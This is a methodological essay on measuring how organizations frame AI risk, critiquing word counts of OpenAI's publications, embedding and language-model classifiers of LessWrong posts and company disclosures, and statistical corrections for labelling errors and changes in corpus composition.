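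| Year | Safe | Risk | Policy | Alignment | Responsible | Trustworthy | Governance | Benefit humanity | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 143 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 83 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 27 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
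| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 20 | 57 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 92 | 37 | 50 | 32 | 33 | 18 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 122 | 40 | 28 | 51 | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 57 | 18 | 37 | 24 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

They also searched for forms of "ethic" and read the documents that contained them. These forms appeared in only 16 web articles (3.8 percent), compared with 31 publications (17.2 percent). They concluded that talk of safety and risk dominates OpenAI's public communication, that the company increasingly omits ethics vocabulary, and that this is ethics-washing.

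OpenAI's use of "safe" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, but these are raw counts, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. For the rate to have stayed the same, OpenAI would have had to publish about 11 times as many words in 2024 as in 2022. Growth in output could explain a good part of the increase, but probably not all of it. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem because both counts come from the same body of text. "Safe" appeared about as often as "alignment" in 2022 and 17 times as often in 2024.

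Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. In their study of 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies, the number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643. The share rose only 15-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 percent, because the corpus also grew.

The last row of OpenAI's table covers only seven months, which accounts for most of the fall in "safe" from 687 to 322. At the same pace, a full year would have had about 552 mentions, a decline of a fifth rather than more than half. "Responsible" would have reached about 63, its highest count so far. These estimates multiply by 12/7, which assumes that OpenAI publishes evenly through the year, so comparing January to July in each year would be safer. Jaworski and Sutton left their incomplete 2026 data out of year-on-year comparisons. Partial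 years can also distort shares, since companies that report early in the year may differ from those that report late.

Word counts can also combine different meanings of the same word. OpenAI's use of "policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, a policy is the program's rule for choosing its next action. Wilfley and colleagues found phrases such as "policy gradient" and "train policy" from around 2017, but "usage policy" and "policy proposals" by 2023 and 2024. A reader who saw only the yearly counts might think that OpenAI lost interest in government after 2017 and regained it after ChatGPT.

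Wilfley and colleagues noticed this and called it semantic drift. *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions* (2024) distinguishes words that have different meanings in different contexts from words that acquire a new meaning over time. "Policy" fits the first category better, because it already had both its meanings in 2017. The meaning OpenAI's writers usually needed changed with their subject matter. A researcher can correct for this by counting the two meanings separately, using phrases or a sample read by hand.

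The comparison of web articles with publications has a different fault. A longer document is likelier to contain any given word at least once, even if its author uses the word at the same rate. For a word with probability p at each position, the chance that a document of L words contains it is roughly:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

Length alone could explain why 17.2 percent of OpenAI's publications contain a form of "ethic" but only 3.8 percent of its web articles do, if the publications are on average about five times as long, which is quite plausible. If OpenAI's writers used a form of the word once in every 25,000 words in both, about 4 percent of 1,000-word articles and about 18 percent of 5,000-word papers would contain it. Wilfley and colleagues attribute the gap to audience, reasoning that academic readers expect some mention of ethics. They may be right, but showing it would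 require rates per 10,000 words or passages of equal length.

Growth in document length can also distort trends. Jaworski and Sutton cite earlier research showing that US annual reports have grown longer and more repetitive. As reports lengthen, the share mentioning almost any given risk would rise, even if companies gave that risk no more weight.

### From missing "ethics" to ethics-washing

Wilfley and colleagues describe ethics-washing as using ethics to improve a company's reputation instead of treating it as a binding constraint. A company doing this would presumably talk about ethics, and OpenAI hardly uses the word. But they argue that "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" serve the same purpose, because these words let a company sound careful while avoiding questions about justice and power.

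Some of their evidence supports this. Of the 16 web articles with a form of "ethic", 11 used it once and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and the word came from his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used "ethics" in the text. So the company used the word as a label more often than it discussed ethics by name. But the label also covers safety, so an article about safety alone could still fit it.

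The claim that OpenAI "increasingly" omits the word "ethics" has less support. The count was zero in every year until 2019 and highest in 2024. The word's share of all words may have fallen, but 16 mentions in a decade are too few to establish a trend.

Even the total of 16 for "ethics" is doubtful. Eleven articles with one mention and five with two or three make at least 21 mentions, but the row for "ethics" adds up to 16, the number of these articles. The row may therefore count articles, or leave out forms such as "ethical". The row for "safe" must count mentions, because its figure for 2024 alone is larger than the number of articles in the corpus. This hardly affects the large gap between the two words, but a ratio of 687 to 7 may compare mentions with articles.

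A more serious objection is that a text can discuss an ethical problem without using the word "ethics". OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) tests whether the chatbot answers people differently depending on the gender, race or ethnicity their names suggest. Discrimination is a central subject of AI ethics, yet the post contains neither "ethics" nor "safety". A count of "ethics" would miss it unless the dictionary also included terms such as "fairness", "bias" and "stereotype".

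The post doesn't rule out ethics-washing by OpenAI either. A company could publish a fairness study for its reputation and ignore the results when it releases a product. Checking for this would require comparing what the company wrote with what it did, such as whether a poor result delayed a release or who had the authority to delay it. Wilfley and colleagues recommend research on how such statements correspond to technical practice. Until someone does that research, the counts support only the conclusion that OpenAI's website discusses AI's problems in the language of safety and risk and seldom calls them ethical.

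### Extinction or content moderation

The increase in "safe" does not by itself show an increase in catastrophic framing, because the count combines different kinds of risk. In April 2024 OpenAI published a commitment to child safety. A year later it published an update to its Preparedness Framework, which Wilfley and colleagues cite as an example of putting catastrophic scenarios in the foreground. Every use of "safety" in either document adds one to the same total.

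Writers on AI use "safety" just as broadly, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini showed with their two conceptions of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a lot of safety work on the immediate problems of current systems. A dictionary can unintentionally reproduce this breadth. *Brainrot* (2026), a study arguing that AI researchers overlook deskilling and addiction, searches papers for safety words that include "harm", "threat", "risk" and "jailbreak", along with terms for narrower topics such as toxicity and children. That list suits a general search for safety work, but it can't distinguish a paper on human extinction from one on toxic chatbot replies.

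The work that "safety" refers to can also change while the word stays the same. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on understanding how models work fell from 55.9 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Work on robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose from 18 to 60 percent. Counting uses of "safety" would not reveal this shift. The count would fall, however, when the UK's AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, even if its staff kept doing the same work.

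Counting phrases helps because "child safety" and "existential risk" are much less ambiguous than "safety" and "risk". It also reveals names that inflate a count. OpenAI's 121 uses of "safe" in 2019 include references to Safety Gym, a set of software environments for testing whether a program can learn without breaking safety rules. But many of the most common phrases don't mention a harm. Wilfley and colleagues found "safety incident" between 2020 and 2022, "safety risk" in 2023 and 2024, and "safety testing" in 2025. These phrases suggest that OpenAI was building procedures, but the procedures could be for stopping a chatbot from giving medical advice or from helping to build a weapon.

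A program can also check the text around each match, called a context window. For example, it could search the 50 words on either side of every "safety" for other terms. "Extinction", "superintelligence" or "human control" would suggest catastrophic framing, and "harassment", "minors" or "self-harm" would suggest content moderation. Uses with neither kind of term would be counted separately, to show how many the method can't classify. A wider window catches explanations further from the match, but it is also more likely to pick up the next topic on the page.

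Jaworski and Sutton kept two paragraphs before and after each AI-related term, and didn't count vague words such as "automation" as matches on their own. When they checked 474 of the resulting passages, they judged that the matching term didn't refer to AI in 165 of them, more than a third. Framings are less concrete than AI, so a word list for them is unlikely to do better without checking.

The window gave a language model enough text to label, and the method didn't rely on counting the words in it. Counting would also miss the author's stance, since someone who dismisses the fear of extinction still uses the word "extinction".

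## Automatic classifiers: example sentences and language models

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts. If it works with meanings instead of single words, it can catch a warning that contains none of the words in a keyword dictionary, such as "one day the machines may no longer need us". Researchers have built such classifiers for AI risk by comparing texts with example sentences and, more recently, by asking a language model to label texts from a list of categories.

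### Posts on LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

A computer can compare meanings only if it has them as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The program that produces it has learned from a great deal of writing to give similar lists to texts of similar meaning. Researchers usually measure how alike two lists a and b are by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + ... + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + ... + bₙ²))

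The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A study of the forum LessWrong used this method on 884 posts tagged as being about AI risk or alignment, dated from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. The researchers first read a small selection closely and found two ways of writing about risk. In "abstract" posts, writers reason about future systems that are dangerous because of their own goals. In "tangible" posts, they discuss people misusing existing systems and cite what those systems have been shown to do.

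The team then wrote 32 example sentences for each category. One abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips". A tangible one was "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols". A program computed the similarity between each post and all 64 sentences, splitting long posts into pieces and averaging the results. Each post got a score for each category:

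score = 0.7 × (similarity to the best-matching sentence) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32 sentences)

Each post got the label with the higher score. Suppose a post's best match among the tangible sentences is 0.60 and its average is 0.25, while the figures for the abstract sentences are 0.50 and 0.40. The tangible score is 0.42 + 0.075 = 0.495 and the abstract score is 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47, so the post is labeled tangible. The averages alone would have made it abstract, so a close match with a single example sentence can determine the label.

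To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 40 posts and then agreed on a final label for each. The classifier matched 34 of the 40 final labels, or 85 percent. With so few posts, the true figure could plausibly be between about 71 and 93 percent.

The study describes this as better than the agreement between its human coders, which was 80.1 percent. The comparison is unfair to the coders, because the program was measured against the final label and the coders against one another. With three coders and two labels, 80 percent agreement between pairs means all three agreed on about 70 percent of posts and split two to one on the rest. If the final label usually followed the majority, the average coder matched it about 90 percent of the time. The program was therefore probably a little less accurate than a person, though still respectable for such a cheap method.

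### How much of the rise is real

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent in the year after. For a stricter measure, the researchers dropped every post whose highest score was below 0.35, which left 55 percent of the data. They then subtracted each post's abstract score from its tangible score. The averages for the two years differed by 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

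They call this effect medium-to-large, but 0.41 falls short of medium by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough benchmarks, which were 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. If the scores followed a bell curve and someone picked one post at random from each year, the later post would be more tangible about 61 percent of the time.

Part of even this rise may come from the method. One of the tangible example sentences names ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before its release. A 2023 post that mentions ChatGPT will tend to be closer to that sentence than a 2022 post making the same point about an older chatbot. Since the best match makes up 70 percent of the score, this one sentence could raise the scores of many posts. The stricter measure doesn't fix this, because a post that closely matches an example gets a high score and stays in the sample. Replacing product names with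 "a chatbot" in both the posts and the examples, then running the program again, would be a simple check. If most of the rise remained, the evidence for a real change would be much stronger.

The timing is also slightly odd, because the study's monthly graph shows the move towards tangible risk starting before ChatGPT came out. The researchers attribute this to monthly averaging. That would explain a line that slopes up from November's average to December's, but not a high average for November itself, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. The effect after GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller (d = 0.29), but every post written after GPT-4 was also written after ChatGPT, so the two effects are hard to separate.

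It also matters whether the same people changed what they wrote about or new people arrived with different interests. The study supports the first explanation, reporting that, under a lenient threshold, 94 percent of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The collection had 454 authors and roughly 900 posts, and at most 39.5 percent of the posts in either year were tangible. That makes fewer than 360 tangible posts, so unless many of them had several authors, at most about 80 percent of the authors can have written one.

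Both categories can include posts about catastrophe, as the researchers noticed, and this is the bigger problem for anyone studying catastrophic framing. A post on how today's models could help terrorists build a weapon is tangible, and so is one on a chatbot that writes malware. The categories combine the date of the AI system, the cause of the harm and the kind of evidence, but leave out severity. Tangible posts could therefore become more common without any change in how much LessWrong users worried about mass death.

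The texts also don't come from organizations. Some people who work at AI safety organizations post on LessWrong, but they write there as individuals, for readers who know the subject well. The study is decent evidence that a community close to these organizations shifted its attention somewhat towards present systems in 2023, but it doesn't show that the organizations' websites and grant calls did the same.

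### Handing the codebook to a language model

The LessWrong researchers also tried a dictionary, which left about 60 percent of the texts unclassified, and FLAN-T5, an early language model, which misclassified most of the texts. They expected a newer model to do much better but lacked the hardware to run one. Most researchers now start with a newer model.

Instructing a language model is similar to instructing a human coder. The researcher writes a prompt with category definitions, rules for doubtful cases and sometimes a few worked examples, then adds the passage and asks for a label. Unlike a list of example sentences, a prompt can include the codebook's rules on the author's stance. If the prompt also asks the model to quote the words that justify its label, a person can check the decision in seconds, and a simple search will show whether the quotation occurs in the text.

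The fullest recent example is the study of company disclosures by Saeri and colleagues. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Each randomly drawn company counted nine times in estimates for the top 1,000.

The team searched the companies' websites and used a language model to sort 13,999 results by relevance, and a person made the final decision on each. They also emailed 178 companies to ask what was missing, and 16 replied. A program then searched the documents for 165 terms and extracted the text around each match, producing 7,085 passages.

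OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the passages in two steps. It first decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, and if so, it identified which of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy applied, with a quotation and a confidence rating for each. The prompt excluded product descriptions, general remarks about risk with no link to AI, and the views of outsiders, such as shareholders' proposals.

People independently coded 500 of the passages. The kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, depending on the coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between humans. To compare which risks the coders identified, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. If one coder chooses discrimination, privacy and fraud and the other chooses only discrimination and privacy, the similarity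 is 2/3. The average similarity was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. The model was about as good as another human coder, and perhaps more consistent.

Finally, a person reviewed the model's labels, the quotations and the original documents, and decided whether each company acknowledged each risk. This took 4,800 decisions, covering 200 companies and 24 risks. The check is better at removing false positives than at finding what the model missed, because the reviewer worked from the passages the model had labelled. Missed passages have a limited effect on the results, since a company needed only one clear passage to count and most large companies repeat themselves. Still, the published shares are more likely to be too low than too high.

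Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none (95 percent confidence interval 54 to 70). Among the 100 largest, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination and 35 percent weapons and cyberattacks, but only 4 percent acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2 percent misalignment. None acknowledged that companies or states might race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The risks experts rated most severe were not the ones companies acknowledged most often (correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28).

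Some of the groups are very small. Two of the 13 general-purpose AI developers (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment, so one more would have raised the figure to 23 percent.

The study can't show a trend because only 34 of its 539 documents date from 2023 or earlier. The team mostly wanted each company's latest report. Its method of labeling documents is still a good one to follow. To use it on AI safety organizations, a researcher would replace the 24 risks with codebook fields such as severity and stance, and collect documents from every year.

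### Comparing published scores

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is misleading for rare categories, just as raw agreement between coders is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paragraphs belong in the category "catastrophic". A program gives 60 paragraphs that label, and 40 of them belong there. It makes 30 mistakes (20 false alarms and 10 misses), so its accuracy is 97 percent. But a program that never used the label would have an accuracy of 95 percent.

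Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged paragraphs that really belong to the category, here 40/60 = 0.67. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the category's true members that the program finds, here 40/50 = 0.80. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.73. The program that never used the label would score 0. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

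Published accuracy scores for classifying AI risks vary a lot. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the risks that developers mention on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and the study kept any label that appeared at least twice. When tested against the MIT repository's own seven domains, this method had an accuracy of 83 percent and a macro F1 of 0.81.

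In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to label harms described in news articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers first coded 1,060 of these harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.97. GPT-4o's macro F1 against their labels was only 0.60 on 12 broad categories.

| Study | Texts | Categories | Agreement between humans | Machine against humans |
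|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong study | Forum posts | 2 | 80.1% | 85% accuracy |
| Rao and colleagues | Risks in the MIT repository | 7 | Not reported | 83% accuracy, macro F1 0.81 |
| Allaham and colleagues | Harms in the news | 12 | Alpha 0.97 | Macro F1 0.60 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Company documents | Any risk or none | Kappa 0.43–0.72 | Kappa 0.64–0.88 |

GPT-4o produced both scores, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.60 comes mostly from the tasks. The MIT repository consists of short descriptions by people trying to define a risk, and there were fewer categories to choose from. In the news study, the two human coders agreed almost completely on distinctions that GPT-4o often failed to reproduce, so high agreement between people doesn't guarantee that a model will do well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably score higher on both tasks.

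They wouldn't be perfect, because many of these "errors" are disagreements about overlapping categories. One entry in the MIT repository covers the risk that AI-generated content spreads false information, discrimination and leaks of private data. It is listed under discrimination, while GPT-4o chose misinformation, and both are defensible. In the news study, only 155 of the 1,060 labels (14.6 percent) were plainly wrong. A codebook that allows several labels per passage would remove much of this problem.

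How people check the labels also affects the score. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with hand labels on a sample of 50 risks, 84 percent matched. When they later reviewed the labels in the finished catalog, they judged fewer than 1 percent to be wrong. They had cleaned up the catalog in between, but most of the difference probably comes from the kind of check. People will accept a reasonable label they are shown, even if they would have chosen another. Coders should therefore label the test passages before they see the machine's labels.

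Allaham and colleagues dealt with the low score by analyzing only the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70, one of which was existential risk. This choice can distort estimates of how common a category is. The number of passages that a program puts in a category, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. In the example above that is 0.80/0.67, or 1.2, so the program overstates the category by a fifth. The team notes that some of the categories it kept had a precision in the low to mid sixties. Selecting for high recall while tolerating low precision favors categories that the model uses too often. The finding that 7.24 percent of the articles mentioned existential risks may therefore be somewhat too high.

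### When the prompt decides the result

A researcher who uses a language model has to choose the model, the prompt wording and various settings, and often several options are equally reasonable. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels.

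They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind social scientists care about, such as whether tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. They tested each one first with the human labels and then with the machine's. A conclusion counted as wrong if the machine's labels made a significant difference insignificant, made an insignificant one significant, or reversed the direction of the difference.

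Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, showed a difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32 percent of cases and the opposite difference in another 4 percent. The combined risk of a wrong conclusion was 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. The risk varied widely by task, from 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some models on some tasks that involved classifying frames, which is also what measuring the framing of AI risk requires.

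These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. A result whose p-value changes from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion, although hardly anything has changed, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword, which few researchers would do in a real study. The models are also old, and more capable models made fewer errors. But even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by about 40 percent on average, which could turn a drop of ten percentage points in catastrophic framing into one of six or fourteen.

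A researcher who wants a particular answer can usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Readers who see only the published combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Researchers could address this by committing to a model and prompt in advance, or by publishing the results of every combination they tried.

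*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests testing whether labels stay the same across several models, several prompts and repeated runs of the same prompt, which it treats as the machine equivalent of having several coders. If the share of catastrophic paragraphs is 12 percent with one prompt and 25 percent with another, neither number deserves much trust. But several models can also agree and all be wrong, because different language models often make highly correlated errors, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

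### Retired models

When an AI company withdraws an older language model, nobody outside the company can run the same prompt on it again. Studies that used the model to label text then become hard to replicate. This affects much of the field, since models from OpenAI's GPT family appeared in more than 80 percent of the 93 papers on automatic labelling that Baumann and colleagues reviewed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, solve this problem and performed about as well in the same tests. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 31.2 percent for GPT-4o, 31.5 percent for one version of Alibaba's Qwen and 31.6 percent for one version of Meta's Llama. A researcher who prefers a proprietary model can publish its labels and quotations along with the texts, so that others can at least check the labels even if they can't reproduce them.

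Retired models cause problems, especially for studies that run for years. Suppose a team labels documents from 2020 to 2025 with one model, its maker withdraws that model, and the team labels the 2026 documents with the successor. If the new model applies the label "catastrophic" more readily, the graph will show a rise in 2026 even if the organizations' language has not changed. The team has to relabel all the old documents with the new model, or at least enough of them to measure the difference between the two models.

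### Errors that don't cancel out

A classifier's mistakes, like disagreements between two coders, may cancel out in the overall share. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no consistent direction, from systematic ones, such as when a model consistently mislabels certain topics or styles. Systematic errors can invalidate a comparison even if the classifier's overall accuracy is high.

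Suppose that nonprofits and companies both use catastrophic framing in 20 percent of their paragraphs. Nonprofits write bluntly, and a model finds 90 percent of their catastrophic paragraphs. Companies write more cautiously, and it finds 60 percent of theirs. If there are no false alarms, the results will be 18 percent for nonprofits and 12 percent for companies, even though the true rates are equal. Collecting more documents will only make these wrong estimates more precise. A false change between years can appear in the same way if organizations change their style. As *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) puts it, choosing a model means choosing "a particular error profile", and another model might have produced a different gap.

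Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, ran a simulation in which 90 percent of the machine's labels were correct. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, contained it only 40 percent of the time.

### Correcting the estimate by hand

Egami and colleagues' solution, design-based supervised learning, combines the machine's labels for every document with human labels for a random sample. The researcher uses the sample to estimate the machine's average error, then subtracts it.

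Suppose a model labels 2,000 of 10,000 paragraphs, or 20 percent, as catastrophic. The researcher draws 200 paragraphs at random and has people code them without seeing the model's labels. The model labeled 44 of these paragraphs catastrophic. The coders give that label to 30 of the 44 and to 4 others that the model missed, for a total of 34. The model's count in the sample is therefore too high by 10, which is 5 percent of 200. The corrected estimate for the whole corpus is 20 − 5 = 15 percent.

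In general, each document i gets a corrected value:

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here g is the prediction from the machine's label and Y is the human label (1 for catastrophic, 0 for anything else). R is 1 if a person coded the document and 0 if not, and π is the document's probability of entering the hand-coded sample. For a document that nobody coded, the second part is zero and the prediction is unchanged. For a coded one, the formula multiplies the machine's error by 1/π. In the example π is 200/10,000 = 0.02, so each error counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for similar errors among the paragraphs that nobody read. The estimate is the average of the corrected values, which a researcher can also use in a regression, for example to compare types of organization.

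The correction works however inaccurate the machine's predictions are. R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π averages exactly 1. The formula therefore averages g + (Y − g), and the machine's prediction g cancels out, leaving Y. In the full method, g is a separate prediction of the human label, which a program learns from the hand-coded documents. The program splits the documents into groups and predicts the labels in each group using only what it learned from the other groups. Otherwise, the predictions would look more accurate than they are.

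Although the model's labels cancel out on average, using them makes the estimate more precise. In the example, the coders found 34 catastrophic paragraphs among 200, so the sample alone would have given 17 percent, with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The model flagged 22 percent of the sample but only 20 percent of the whole corpus, so the sample happened to contain too many catastrophic-looking paragraphs. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 15 percent and the standard error to about 2.1 points. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to code about 320 paragraphs instead of 200.

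Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 existing datasets, most of them with 100 hand-coded texts each. Three of the tasks show the range of the results:

| Task | Machine's accuracy | Average error, machine only | Typical error, 100 human labels only | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
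| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

For misinformation, the confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time with the machine's labels alone and 96 percent of the time with the combined method. For toxicity, where the machine was hardly better than chance, its labels added almost nothing to the human labels but did no harm. Uncorrected labels sometimes do quite well, as the row for emotion shows, but a researcher can't know when they do without coding a sample by hand.

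The sample must be random, or at least give every document a known, nonzero chance of selection. Many researchers prefer to check the passages the model was unsure about. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but it makes the correction invalid if the other passages had no chance of selection.

Researchers can sample different groups of paragraphs at different rates, which helps when a label is rare. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 paragraphs as catastrophic. A researcher could code 100 of these and 100 of the remaining 9,500. Each error found in the first group would then count 5 times, and each error in the second 95 times. One missed warning in the second group would raise the estimate by almost a full percentage point, so the sample from that group can't be too small.

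The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If coders tend to read every mention of deepfakes as a step towards the collapse of civilization, the corrected estimates for the whole corpus will repeat that mistake. The method works poorly when coders barely agree on how to apply the codebook. The researcher also needs the whole corpus from the start, so documents that arrive later require a new sample.

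### Whether the machine is worth it

Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about corrections because, in their tests, design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false findings but missed many more real differences. The rate of missed differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than when researchers simply mixed human and machine labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels worked best for avoiding wrong conclusions, and it reduced the overall risk to about 20 percent. Even 100 human labels protected better against false findings than any number of uncorrected machine labels.

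The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A corrected estimate has a wide confidence interval because a small human sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, so a study that uses one will miss small differences. The uncorrected mixture finds more of the real differences because it reports more differences overall, including ones that don't exist in 30 percent or more of the cases. Egami and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the truth, and by that standard the combination was at least roughly as good as human labels alone in the tests above. A cautious researcher can report both estimates, since the corrected one requires the human sample anyway.

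*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the probability that a model gives to each label instead of only the most likely label. A paragraph that the model rates 55 percent likely to be catastrophic then no longer counts the same as one it rates 99 percent likely. This can make the corrected estimate more precise for the same amount of human work.

For many questions about AI safety organizations, people could read everything themselves. Reading 3,000 paragraphs at a minute each takes 50 hours, which is much less work than building a classifier and defending it against these objections. A single nonprofit's website over ten years may well contain no more than 3,000 paragraphs. Researchers do need automatic classifiers for corpora like the 7,085 company passages or thousands of policy submissions, and in those cases they should plan to hand-code several hundred passages before writing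 the first prompt.

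## Estimating a change over time and its error

A conclusion about change can be false even if every label is right. The share of catastrophic framing in a correctly labeled corpus could fall by a third while every organization went on writing exactly as before.

### When the mix of organizations changes

Suppose a corpus has two organizations. A uses catastrophic framing in 80 percent of its documents and B in 20 percent, and neither rate changes. In the first year A publishes 60 percent of all the documents, so the overall rate is 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 20 = 56 percent. Then B hires more writers, and A's share of the documents drops to 30 percent. The overall rate falls 18 points, to 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 20 = 38 percent, entirely because of this composition effect.

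Someone who reads documents at random now sees fewer warnings of catastrophe, but this fall does not mean that either organization softened its message.

Demographers have separated the two kinds of change since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing death rates in populations of different ages. For framing, let p be the share of an organization's documents that use it and w the organization's share of all documents. A bar marks the average of the two periods:

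change = Σ w̄ᵢ × (pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + Σ p̄ᵢ × (wᵢ₂ − wᵢ₁)

The first sum is the change within organizations, and the second is the change due to shifts in their weights. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 80 × (−0.30) + 20 × 0.30 = −18.

Usually both parts change. If A had also gone from 80 to 70 percent and B from 20 to 30, the average would have fallen by 14 points, to 42 percent. The formula gives +1 point from changes within organizations and −15 from the change in weights. The +1 is small because the two organizations each moved ten points in opposite directions, which nearly cancel, so a researcher should also publish the figures for each organization.

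The split also depends on the choice of weights. A common variant uses the first period's values instead of averages and puts the remainder in a third term, the interaction. It gives −2 within organizations, −18 from the weights and +6 for the interaction. Both versions are valid, but if the sign of the within-organization change depends on which one is used, the change is too small to support an argument.

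Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied the three-part version to a measure of how much advertised work generative AI could speed up, which a language model had extracted from 9.4 million American job advertisements. The measure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, employers' shift towards other kinds of jobs (defined by occupation, industry and seniority together) accounted for 52 percent of the decline, changed tasks within the same kind of job for 39.5 percent, and the interaction for the rest. A study of AI safety organizations could likewise treat each organization's websites, papers and policy submissions as separate groups, so that a nonprofit doesn't seem to have changed its views just because it started answering government consultations.

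The method is purely descriptive, so it can't explain why B published more. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) notes the same limitation in a closely related technique. The method also fails for an organization that existed in only one of the periods, because there is no p for the other. The usual remedy is a fixed panel of organizations that published throughout. But a panel leaves out organizations founded after it begins, and these may be the main way a field changes, so it's best to report them separately.

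### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

When a machine supplies the labels, the observed share mixes correct labels with false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

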